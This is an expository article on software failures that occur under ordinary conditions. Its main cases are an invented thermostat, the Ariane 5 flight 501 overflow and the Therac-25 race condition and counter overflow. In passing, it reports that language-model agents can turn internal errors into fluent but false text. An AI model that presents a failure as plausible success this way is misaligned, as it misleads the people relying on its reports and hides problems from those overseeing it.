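# Conventional software failures inside the apparent operating domain: Ariane 5, Therac-25 and others

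## What it means for software to fail within its operating domain

A software failure happens when a computer system stops doing what people need it to do. Programs steer aircraft, set radiation doses and balance power grids, so some failures kill people or cost a great deal of money. Engineers build such programs in two ways. To make specified software, also called conventional software, they write down what the program should do and code those rules by hand. A learned model's behaviour comes from parameters, often millions of numbers, that a training procedure fits to examples. An autopilot that holds a set altitude is usually specified software, while a program that picks out pedestrians in camera images is now almost always a learned model.

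People often say that conventional automation fails only when someone pushes it past clear limits, while learned systems fail unpredictably on inputs that look ordinary. If that is right, following the manual is enough to keep a conventional system safe, but not a learned one. The claim about conventional systems is historical, so we can test it against the record of past failures.

### Who makes the claim

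Nobody seems to defend the contrast in quite that absolute form, though some writers come close. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) contrasts AI with "rigidly predictable systems which can be easily verified by their operators". The paper makes this remark in passing and gives no cases to support it. Read charitably, the remark covers only systems simple enough to fit the description. The essay *AI Is Not Software* makes a similarly strong claim that when software fails, "it fails in ways that are entirely determined by the human's instructions". That is true, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can foresee the failure.

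Other versions concern repair more than prediction. According to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, the public has learned that bugs can do terrible harm and that engineers can fix them, a sensible belief that misleads people when they apply it to ChatGPT. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains the technical reason using a program that classifies pictures of cats and dogs. When the program mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and correct, and nobody should expect it to classify every picture correctly.

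The idea of a boundary comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The field calls the problem brittleness, which Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, describes as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries". Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that autonomous systems may do better than people under normal conditions, but "if pushed beyond the bounds of their programming, they may fail, and fail badly". He also lists ordinary software bugs among the causes of failure, and warns that operators of more complex weapons may struggle to tell where the boundaries are, so he does not seem to be making the absolute claim, though the quoted sentence alone resembles it.

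These writers apply the word "brittle" to AI as well as to older automation. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists brittleness among the limits of AI, which performs well only in situations "covered by its programming or its training data". *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, likewise places unpredictable behaviour in novel conditions for which no adequate rules exist, and it treats software defects as a separate, internal source of danger. If both AI and older automation fail at the boundaries of their operating domains, failing there is a poor way to distinguish them.

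Human factors researchers have long distinguished between automation failing and a situation going outside the automation's design specification. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, in which the human operator has to be ready to take over in either case. Automation can therefore fail even when the situation is within its specification.

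Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) draws the contrast most carefully, treating it as a matter of degree. It describes traditional automation as already complex and opaque, and prone to surprising its operators in conditions they seldom meet. It argues that an accurate mental model of an AI system is even harder to form, because there are no distinct rules to inspect and the system may change over time. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Such confusion doesn't prove a software defect, since the automation may have been working as designed, but it is hard to reconcile with the description "easily verified by their operators". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) likewise says that AI can act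 "in unexpected and unreliable ways" and that people have a poor understanding of both automation and AI.

There is little dispute that learned systems make errors inside their operating domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", partly because training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. It is less clear how much conventional software differs in this respect.

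### A thermostat and its faults

A thermostat is close to the hardest test of the idea that conventional software fails inside its limits. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, a reader's summary of a later book by Scharre, uses the programmable thermostat as its model of an automated system whose behaviour "should be predictable to a trained user". The example that follows is an invented thermostat.

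Suppose a family wants its house to stay warm and its pipes not to freeze. This is the requirement, which is what people need the system to achieve in the world. An engineer turns it into a specification, the written description of what the software must do. In this case, the program must read a hall sensor every ten minutes, run the boiler whenever the temperature is below 19 °C, and ignore an isolated stray reading.

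A program can meet its specification without meeting the requirement. If the family lights a fire in the hall, the sensor reads 22 °C, the boiler stays off as specified, and a pipe upstairs freezes and bursts. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) treats the match between requirement and specification as essential and especially hard to establish. People are bad at describing their needs completely, and much of what they need is so obvious to them that they never think to mention it.

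To ignore stray readings, the programmer has the program discard any reading more than 5 degrees from the last one it accepted. This works well for a single glitch. But if someone props the front door open in January and the hall drops from 20 °C to 14 °C between two readings, the program discards the 14. Ten minutes later it discards a 13, because it is still comparing with 20. This continues all night, with the boiler off and the display at 20 °C while the house gets colder.

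A fault is a defect in the design, code or data, here the rule for discarding readings. A failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from what the family needed, here when the boiler should start and doesn't. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows the standard engineering vocabulary, in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or can't perform it within specified limits, and encountering a fault can cause this. Measured against the family's need, the pipe freezing while the fire was burning also counts as a failure. The fault there is in the specification, so checking the code against it wouldn't help.

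Suppose the family has had the thermostat for four winters before anyone props the door open. All that time it contains a latent fault, one that has not yet caused a failure because its trigger has not occurred. Four winters without a failure are decent evidence that the thermostat works with the door closed, but almost no evidence of how it will behave with the door open. Latent faults can remain untriggered for much longer than that. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces the causes back to software design decisions made decades earlier.

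The failure is also systematic, meaning that the design causes it and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A relay wears out at a more or less random time, so a second relay is a sensible precaution, but a second thermostat with the same code would also show 20 °C. Khlaaf cites the international car-safety standard, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause of a systematic failure. Writing the backup program separately may not be enough either, because independent implementations of the same algorithm often fail on many of the same inputs, as the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* points out.

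The thermostat example makes the line from *AI Is Not Software* much less convincing. Human instructions determined every step of the failure, yet nobody in the house could have predicted it without reading the code and then thinking of the door. It may still matter that the code contained a rule someone could read. A learned thermostat, with parameters fitted to records from thousands of houses, might make the same mistake without containing any such rule.

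### Three senses of "envelope"

Engineers call the range of conditions in which a system works its envelope, and the word covers at least three different things.

The stated envelope consists of the operating limits in the system's documents. The thermostat's manual might specify correct operation at room temperatures from −10 °C to 40 °C. Khlaaf calls this kind of description an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the specific operating conditions for which engineers design a system to behave properly.

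The actual envelope is the set of conditions under which the system works as intended, whether or not anyone knows them. The human factors panel *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* used "competence envelope" for much the same thing. The thermostat's actual envelope excludes any real temperature jump of more than 5 degrees between readings.

The apparent operating domain is the set of conditions under which operators and buyers reasonably believe the system works. The family would say "winter", and would take for granted that this includes opening the door.

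Whether the thermostat failed at the edge of its envelope depends on which envelope is meant. An engineer who later finds the discard rule can truthfully say it did, because the hall crossed a sharp limit at 5 degrees. The family can also truthfully disagree, because 14 °C is well inside the range in the manual and an open door is an ordinary event in a house.

Every failure falls outside a system's actual envelope by definition, so "it only fails outside its envelope" is true of any system, including learned ones, and gives a buyer no information. The absolute claim is informative only if "clear limits" means limits that someone had written down or could have seen.

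Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on a written definition of the operating domain. According to the National Academies committee on safety-critical systems, the approach succeeds when engineers define the operating environments and the system then runs in environments similar to those they considered during design. Much therefore depends on what counts as similar, and almost any designer would consider a January evening with the door open similar to one with the door shut.

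People can also make a system look sturdier than it is. Woods reports that empirical studies have repeatedly found systems as designed to be "more brittle than stakeholders realize", yet they fail less often than they otherwise would because people adapt and fill the gaps. If the grandmother has learned to reset the thermostat whenever she airs the hall, everyone else in the house will think it works fine until she goes away and nobody resets it.

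### Three questions to ask of a failure

For Scharre, control over an autonomous system has two parts. The operator can predict what it will do, including the conditions under which it will fail, and can step in when it goes wrong. Three questions find out how much of that control people had in a given case:

1. Did any document state the limit that the system crossed?
2. Could an operator have seen that the system was near it?
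3. Did the system signal that it was failing?

The answer to all three questions is no for the thermostat. Real cases are often less clear. A limit may appear in a developer's notes but never reach the people who run the system. The answer is then yes, but the written limit is of little use to them.

Even people who know that a limit exists can see it approaching only if it lies along some quantity they can watch. The family could watch the temperature but not its distance from the last accepted reading. Some faults give no warning, because the system works perfectly until one exact combination of events occurs. Larwood and colleagues suggest alerting operators as an AI system nears the edge of its operating domain, but they concede that the edge may be hard to detect and call the validation of such domains an open research question. The National Academies committee adds that if the detector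 is itself a learned component, such as a camera system that checks for fog, it will make errors of its own.

Signals of failure matter because damage builds up until someone corrects the problem. In Scharre's example of a thermostat in an empty house, the owners learn how it performed when they get home. A crash is noticeable, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) notes that reliability engineers have long known the most damaging failures in live systems to be harder to notice. In a "gray failure", for example, a cloud service degrades while its failure detectors report that it is healthy. Agents built on language models can do worse by turning an internal error into fluent, plausible and false text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail as a separate dimension of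 reliability. Accuracy scores don't capture this ability, because an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random.

A case counts against the absolute claim when no document stated the limit and no operator could have foreseen it. A failure is more dangerous when it produces no visible error, but a visible failure inside the apparent operating domain also counts. Both conditions have to be judged on the information people had before the failure, because nearly every limit looks clear after an investigation.

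### Famous accidents as evidence

A single well-documented failure under ordinary conditions refutes the claim that software fails only at clear limits, but even a hundred would not show how common such failures are, because famous accidents are a selected sample. They became famous because they killed people, lost large sums of money or embarrassed governments, and they are well documented because somebody paid for an investigation. The sample probably also favours surprising failures, because when a machine breaks after its operators ignore a printed warning, engineers have less to explain and the case is less likely to appear in textbooks.

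Accident reports alone can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the hours in which nothing happened. Commercial jets carry a great deal of software, and their fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, a figure that could not be estimated from accident reports alone. Searches for failures in learned models have the same limitation. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for valid inputs on which world models, which predict how an environment will change, go badly wrong, and warns that the resulting libraries of failures do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. Comparing striking software accidents with striking AI mistakes therefore can't settle which kind of system fails more often on ordinary inputs.

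## A limit hidden in reused code: Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the European satellite launcher Ariane 5 on its first flight is probably the best case for the idea that conventional software fails only at its limits. A number in the guidance software became too large for the space programmers had given it, which is about as definite a limit as software can have. On 4 June 1996 the launcher took off from Kourou in French Guiana, flew normally for about half a minute, swerved, broke up and exploded at an altitude of roughly 4 km. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme.

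The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart appointed an independent board to investigate. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), draws on unusually good evidence. Searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, engineers read the data in their memories, and simulations using the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

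### From the launch pad to the break-up

The Ariane 5 launcher tracked which way it was pointing and how fast it was moving with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit sent angles and velocities to the main on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to keep the launcher on course. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running as a backup. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as that of a unit already flying on the older Ariane 4.

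Before launch, the unit must align itself by finding the direction of gravity and then using the Earth's rotation to find north. The calculation assumes that the launcher is standing still in a known place. Once the launcher moves, the alignment function treats real motion as sensor error, so its results are meaningless. On Ariane 5 the function had no use after lift-off, but it kept running.

The reason lies in the Ariane 4 countdown. On that launcher, the unit entered flight mode 9 seconds before zero, and controllers could still halt the countdown for a few seconds after that. A fresh alignment would then take 45 minutes or more, which could make them miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had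 a different preparation sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would have the same software. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. In *Logiciels*, a talk given four months after the accident, Berry (1996) lists that attitude among the maxims that logically lead software projects to failure.

On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before main engine ignition. Alignment was therefore due to stop 47 seconds after ignition, about 40 seconds into the flight, but the launcher was lost about 30 seconds into the flight.

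One of the alignment results was the horizontal bias, or BH, an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program computed BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can form 2^16 = 65,536 patterns, which a signed integer divides between negative and non-negative numbers to cover the range from −32,768 to 32,767. An integer overflow occurs when a number is outside the range its storage can hold.

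*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) explains that airborne systems often scale a physical quantity to fill the available integers, so the integer is not necessarily a velocity in metres per second. In an example with invented numbers, the integers represent values from −25 to 25, so 20 becomes 26,214 and values above 25 cannot be represented.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. If the converted value grew steadily from zero at lift-off to the limit of 32,767 after 30 seconds, it rose by about 1,090 per second. On Ariane 4, at a fifth of that rate, it would have reached only about 8,700 when alignment stopped after 40 seconds, a little over a quarter of the limit. The real growth was surely not linear, but this rough estimate fits the Board's finding that the Ariane 4 trajectory kept BH below the limit with an adequate margin.

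The backup unit overflowed first, 36.7 seconds after ignition, and its computer shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent a diagnostic pattern instead of attitude data, and the on-board computer processed the pattern as flight data. The pattern looked like a large deviation from course, which had not occurred, and the computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. This turned the launcher more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel through the air. Aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

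### Why the conversion was unprotected

The designers had analysed each operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk of overflow. Every extra check takes processing time, and they had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected only four of the variables. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

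Protecting BH would have taken only a few lines of code. A French article on software disasters, *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, reproduces what it presents as the unit's code for a related variable, the vertical bias. That code replaces any value above 32,767 with 32,767 and any value below −32,768 with −32,768. The same lines would have given BH a wrong value in flight, presumably without consequence, because nothing on Ariane 5 needed the alignment results by then.

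The reasoning about BH is open to question even for Ariane 4. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) write in *Design by Contract* that it was sound and stopped holding only because Ariane 5 flew differently. But the Board saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it found that the designers had not fully understood what values BH could take once alignment ran after lift-off. BH did stay small on Ariane 4, so the designers' conclusion was true for that rocket, but their argument for it seems to have been weak. A proper argument would have named the trajectory as a premise, which an Ariane 5 engineer could have compared with the new flight path.

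The project partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave the three variables unprotected. The source code did not directly justify this, and the volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this. Berry points out that if the purpose was to save computing time, removing the useless alignment code from Ariane 5 would have saved more.

### Why the identical backup could not help

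The overflow occurred in an unneeded calculation, but the specification made it fatal. It required the unit to respond to any exception, meaning any error the processor detected while running the program, by reporting the failure on the data bus, saving the details in memory and stopping its processor. A stopped unit was of no further use, because recalculating the launcher's attitude in flight is too difficult.

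The Board traced this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If a component burns out, it makes sense to shut the unit down and let the backup take over. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million.

That calculation holds only if the units fail independently. The two Ariane units ran the same code on almost the same measurements, so an overflow in one made an overflow in the other practically certain. The chance of losing both units to this fault was therefore about the same as the chance of losing one. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several copies or backups fail at once for the same reason. On flight 501, the shutdown rule switched off both units even though their hardware still worked.

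Adding more identical units would not have helped. Le Lann recalls a standard result for systems that vote on the correct value. If up to f units may send wrong values, the system needs more than 2f units in total, so it needs three to tolerate one bad unit. But all copies of the Ariane software would have overflowed together, however many there were. Le Lann concludes that engineers must either prove the design free of such faults or make the redundant units different from one another, though even separately written programs often share errors.

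The Board described software as "an expression of a highly detailed design" that does not fail in the way a mechanical system does. Berry similarly notes that engineers can say roughly how long a mechanical part will last, but he sees little meaning in a probability of bugs, because changing two characters can completely transform a program. The failure on flight 501 was systematic, because the code would also have stopped on any Ariane 4 flight given the same numbers.

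The Ariane programme had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. The Board wanted engineers to assume the opposite, that software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. Many of its recommendations apply that view:

- Sensors should keep sending their best available data after an error, and where feasible an error should stop only the task in which it occurs.
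- Engineers should count software failures when they decide which components are critical, particularly where a single failure could end the mission.
- Reviewers should identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, and verify the range of each variable.
- No function should run in flight unless the flight needs it.

ESA promised to act on all the recommendations in *Ariane 501* (1996), a public statement issued four days after the date of the report. It would switch off or inhibit alignment after lift-off, keep the processor running when the unit detected a fault, and simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

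### How testing missed the fault

The unit went through rigorous environmental tests, some harsher than anything expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. A test bench can't reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers can feed in simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable supplies the rotation. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran it, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

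The facility that simulated whole flights offered another opportunity to find the error. Its tests were closed-loop: the on-board computer's commands changed the simulated flight, which changed the data the computer received. The original plan put the real inertial units in this loop. In 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, because the units should already have been fully qualified on their own and the test electronics could not match their precision. Simulating the units' failure modes also required a model. Finally, the real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which made them harder to connect.

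The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had given too little weight to the purpose of the test. A system test is supposed to check the whole system for its particular use, which neither separate qualification nor previous service on Ariane 4 could do. A software model also contains only what its developers know about the real unit, so it was unlikely to reveal a limit they had overlooked. Because the equipment tests left out the trajectory and the closed-loop simulations replaced the real unit with a model, the real unit was first exposed to the trajectory on launch day.

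Reuse made these omissions look reasonable. The software had a good record on Ariane 4, but that record covered only Ariane 4 trajectories, so it was little evidence of how the software would behave on Ariane 5. The Therac-25 radiation machine, whose software partly came from the earlier Therac-20, is another well-known example of this problem with reuse. The pattern is older than software. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an online overview of the case, cites the engineer Henry Petroski's history of bridges, in which failures often came when builders extended a design whose careful first version had succeeded.

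### The dispute over the cause

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software. Engineers soon began to argue about whether this diagnosis was right.

Jézéquel and Meyer consider it unacceptable that engineers reused a module with no precise specification attached. They recommend design by contract, in which programmers specify what the users of each piece of code must guarantee and what the code guarantees in return. The conversion routine would have had a precondition (a requirement on its input) that the horizontal bias must not exceed a named maximum. A quality team checking every call against every precondition would then have noticed that Ariane 5 violated this one. Jézéquel and Meyer think the method would probably have prevented the crash. They don't blame the programmers for omitting an in-flight check, since engineers who have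 proved that a condition cannot occur are entitled not to test for it.

This explains why the reused code gave its new users no warning. Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, doubts that a contract would have been enough. The original team thought an overflow improbable, so it might have omitted the precondition or written it incorrectly. Jézéquel and Meyer's example guards against large positive values but not large negative ones, which would also overflow. Reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile to notice a violation, and the partners had deliberately left it out of the specification. Running the tests with contracts switched on would not have helped unless they used the Ariane 5 trajectory. An integrated test with the real unit would have exposed the problem without any change to the code.

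Garlington's criticism shows that, whatever the programming method, a written limit is useful only if someone compares it with the new conditions. In his reply, Jézéquel agrees that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and insists only that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language used for the Ariane code, said that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash, and that no programming language can force people to do things right.

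Le Lann objects to calling the failure a software error. He argues that how fast a launcher will move sideways is a matter of physics, which a programmer can't be expected to guess. In his view, the systems engineers, who divide the launcher into subsystems and specify each one, should have supplied the range of BH and stated when alignment had to stop. He adds that if engineers had built the conversion as an electronic circuit with the same 16 bits of storage, the flight would have failed in the same way, and investigators would have called it a hardware error.

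Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, goes further and names a single root cause, the failure to capture the fact that Ariane 5 needed no alignment after lift-off. The software on flight 501 suited an imaginary launcher halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. Flights 502 and 503 succeeded with alignment inhibited after lift-off, so nobody had to correct the conversion to make them work. *The Ariane 5 Failure* calls this argument compelling.

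The thought experiment does show that "programming error" is too narrow a description. The claim about a single cause is harder to accept. Switching off alignment would have saved the launcher, but so would protecting the conversion, and a unit that kept sending usable attitude data after the error might have saved it too. The later flights show only that inhibiting alignment was enough to prevent a repetition.

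Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collects explanations he had heard for the failure, which reflect the standpoints of programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, and considers all of them valid. He adds poor risk management as another explanation, because nobody revisited the decision about BH as the project changed. He thinks the decision was correct when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. The Board found little analysis behind the decision, so "correct" may be too generous, but he is right that the same code went from safe to fatal without anyone editing it.

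### Whether anyone could have seen the limit

The Board noted that the unit's system specification gave no operational restrictions arising from how its makers had built it. It thought that declaring such restrictions would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer write that an obscure part of a mission document did say that the bias had to fit in 16 bits. Garlington finds the Board's wording ambiguous on this point and reads it as referring to the justification for the missing protection. The limit may therefore have been stated somewhere, but not in the specification, where an Ariane 5 engineer would have looked for it.

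No operator could have seen the limit approaching. Nothing in the countdown was related to the failure, and the launcher behaved normally until 36 seconds after ignition. BH was an internal value in a function that no longer had a purpose. Even a controller watching it on a screen would have needed to know about the 16-bit conversion, and would have had about half a minute to recognize the danger.

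Both units detected the error and reported it, as the specification required. The report was useless because the on-board computer treated the diagnostic data as measurements and used them to steer.

The failure fell inside Ariane 5's apparent operating domain. This was an ordinary launch on the intended trajectory, in acceptable weather and with the engines performing within specification. The people responsible for it had good reason to believe that a guidance unit qualified for Ariane 5 could handle such a flight. Someone defending the boundary claim can fairly say that the software had left the conditions it was designed for, and that the failure was predictable in principle, since anyone who ran the real software with the Ariane 5 trajectory would have seen it, as the investigators did afterwards. But although the limit was exact, it was not clear in the sense the absolute claim needs,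 because the specification did not mention it and nobody flying the launcher could have anticipated it.

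## Tasks that interfere with each other: Therac-25 and the 2003 blackout alarm

The Ariane 5 overflow would have happened on every flight along the same trajectory. Some software faults are harder to identify because the same inputs in the same order can give a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. This can happen when a computer runs several tasks at once and the tasks share data.

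### Two tasks and one number

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of tasks that share data. Imagine a car park with an entrance and an exit, and a computer that runs one task for each. Both tasks update a single stored number, the count of free spaces. To do this, a task reads the number, adds or subtracts one, and writes the result back. One car now drives in just as another drives out, with 10 spaces free:

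| Time | Entrance task | Exit task | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 ms | reads 10 | | 10 |
| 0.5 ms | | reads 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 ms | writes 9 | | 9 |
| 1.5 ms | | writes 11 | 11 |

The car park still has 10 free spaces, but the count is 11 and will stay one too high until somebody corrects it. If either task had finished before the other began, the count would have been right.

Each update takes a millisecond here, so the count goes wrong only when two updates start within a millisecond of each other. With one car a minute through each gate at random times, that happens about once in 30,000 minutes, or every three weeks. A tester who watched the gates for an afternoon would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Programmers usually prevent the error by making the whole update indivisible, so that the second task has to wait for the first. They have known this remedy for decades, but race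 conditions still occur, as one did at Amazon Web Services in 2025.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

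The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used an electron beam, which magnets swept across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped flattener evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of them. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror so that the operator could shine a light along the path and check the aim, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was therefore that the stronger beam would fire while the turntable was in the wrong position.

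On an older model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if the equipment was not in position. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the checking. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from code for a still older machine. The software's tasks shared memory, and a task could be interrupted between reading a shared variable and changing it.

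Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation at the time).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
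| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but well below the 1987 dose | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

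Investigators traced only the last three accidents to particular faults. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima overdose, but nobody could establish this.

### Tyler: an edit within eight seconds

The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before anything went seriously wrong. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, an easy mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned the beam on.

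A keyboard task stored what the operator typed. A treatment task read the chosen mode, loaded the matching beam settings and then set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. A third task positioned the turntable. A shared two-byte variable held the chosen mode and energy, and the treatment task used one byte while the turntable task used the other.

The programmer had meant the treatment task to check for edits while it set the magnets. The check was inside a short delay routine that ran several times during magnet setting, and it worked only while a flag showed that magnet setting was under way. The routine cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so the task missed any later edit. Once the magnets were ready, the task checked another shared variable to see whether the operator had finished typing. That variable recorded that the cursor had reached the command line at the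 bottom of the screen, but not whether it was still there.

The timeline below follows Leveson and Turner's explanation. The 8-second total is theirs, but the times in between are illustrative.

| Time | Operator | Treatment task | Turntable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Enters "x" | Loads X-ray beam settings, starts on the magnets | Selects the X-ray position |
| 2 s | Moves down the form | Ends its first delay and stops noticing edits | |
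| 3 s | Reaches the command line | | |
| 5 s | Goes back up, changes "x" to "e" | Still setting magnets | Selects the electron position |
| 7 s | Returns to the command line | Still setting magnets | |
| 8 s | Sees "e" on the screen | Finishes, finds typing complete, moves on with X-ray settings | |

The turntable was now in position for electrons, but the beam was set for X-rays. The software appears not to have checked that the two matched. This account comes originally from AECL's description to the FDA, which Leveson and Turner say leaves some questions unanswered.

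After a moment the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading of 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

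AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not make Malfunction 54 appear. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The company suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm looked for one and did not find it. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 came up again.

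This time the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and retraced the episode with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got the message to appear. They found that it depended on the speed of the editing, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the failure whenever he wanted. He first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his measuring chamber was saturated, and after adjusting it put the dose at more than 4,000. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the error. He succeeded once Hager told him to type quickly, and the company soon measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

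The operator's skill therefore helped trigger the failure. A beginner typing slowly or an engineer carefully entering test values would have been less likely to trigger it.

### Yakima: one pass in 256

The second Yakima accident happened on 17 January 1987, while AECL was still negotiating its repairs with the FDA. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. The console showed that the beam was ready, and he turned it on with the mirror still in its path.

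The fault involved a variable called Class3, which controlled whether another task checked the turntable. Zero meant that no check was needed, and any other value meant that the task should make one. While the machine waited for the set-up to finish, the treatment task ran the same routine repeatedly, usually several hundred times. The routine had to make Class3 nonzero on every pass, but the code added 1 to the existing value instead of storing a 1 each time.

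Class3 was a single byte, which can hold 2^8 = 256 different values, from 0 to 255. The count therefore ran as follows:

- After pass 1, Class3 was 1, and the other task checked the turntable.
- After pass 255, Class3 was 255, and the other task still made the check.
- On pass 256 the sum was 256, which doesn't fit in a byte, so Class3 went back to 0 and the other task skipped the check.
- On pass 257 it was 1 again, and the checks resumed until pass 512.

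Leveson and Turner explain that the overdose occurred because the operator gave the set command at the moment Class3 returned to zero. The software therefore skipped the check that would have recorded that the turntable was in the wrong place, and it released the full beam.

The computer started its tasks every 0.1 seconds. If the routine ran once in each cycle, Class3 was zero for 0.1 seconds in every 25.6, and a command given at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of arriving while it was zero. That chance seems too high to fit the accident record, given how many patients these machines treated, so the dangerous period was probably shorter than a full cycle. AECL corrected the fault by having the routine store a constant non-zero value in Class3 every time it ran.

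This was an integer overflow, like the one on Ariane 5. The Ariane computer detected its overflow and shut down, but on the Therac-25 the number went back to zero without raising an error, and the software treated zero as meaning that all was well.

### Why the faults stayed hidden

The Therac-20 had the Tyler fault too, but its hardware masked it. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week and then not at all for months. After hearing about Tyler, he found by experiment that certain odd sequences of edits, of the kind beginners make, triggered the same software error. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had only been a nuisance. The Therac-20's clean safety record was evidence that its software and hardware were safe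 together, but AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 without all of the hardware. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared these routines until after the accidents.

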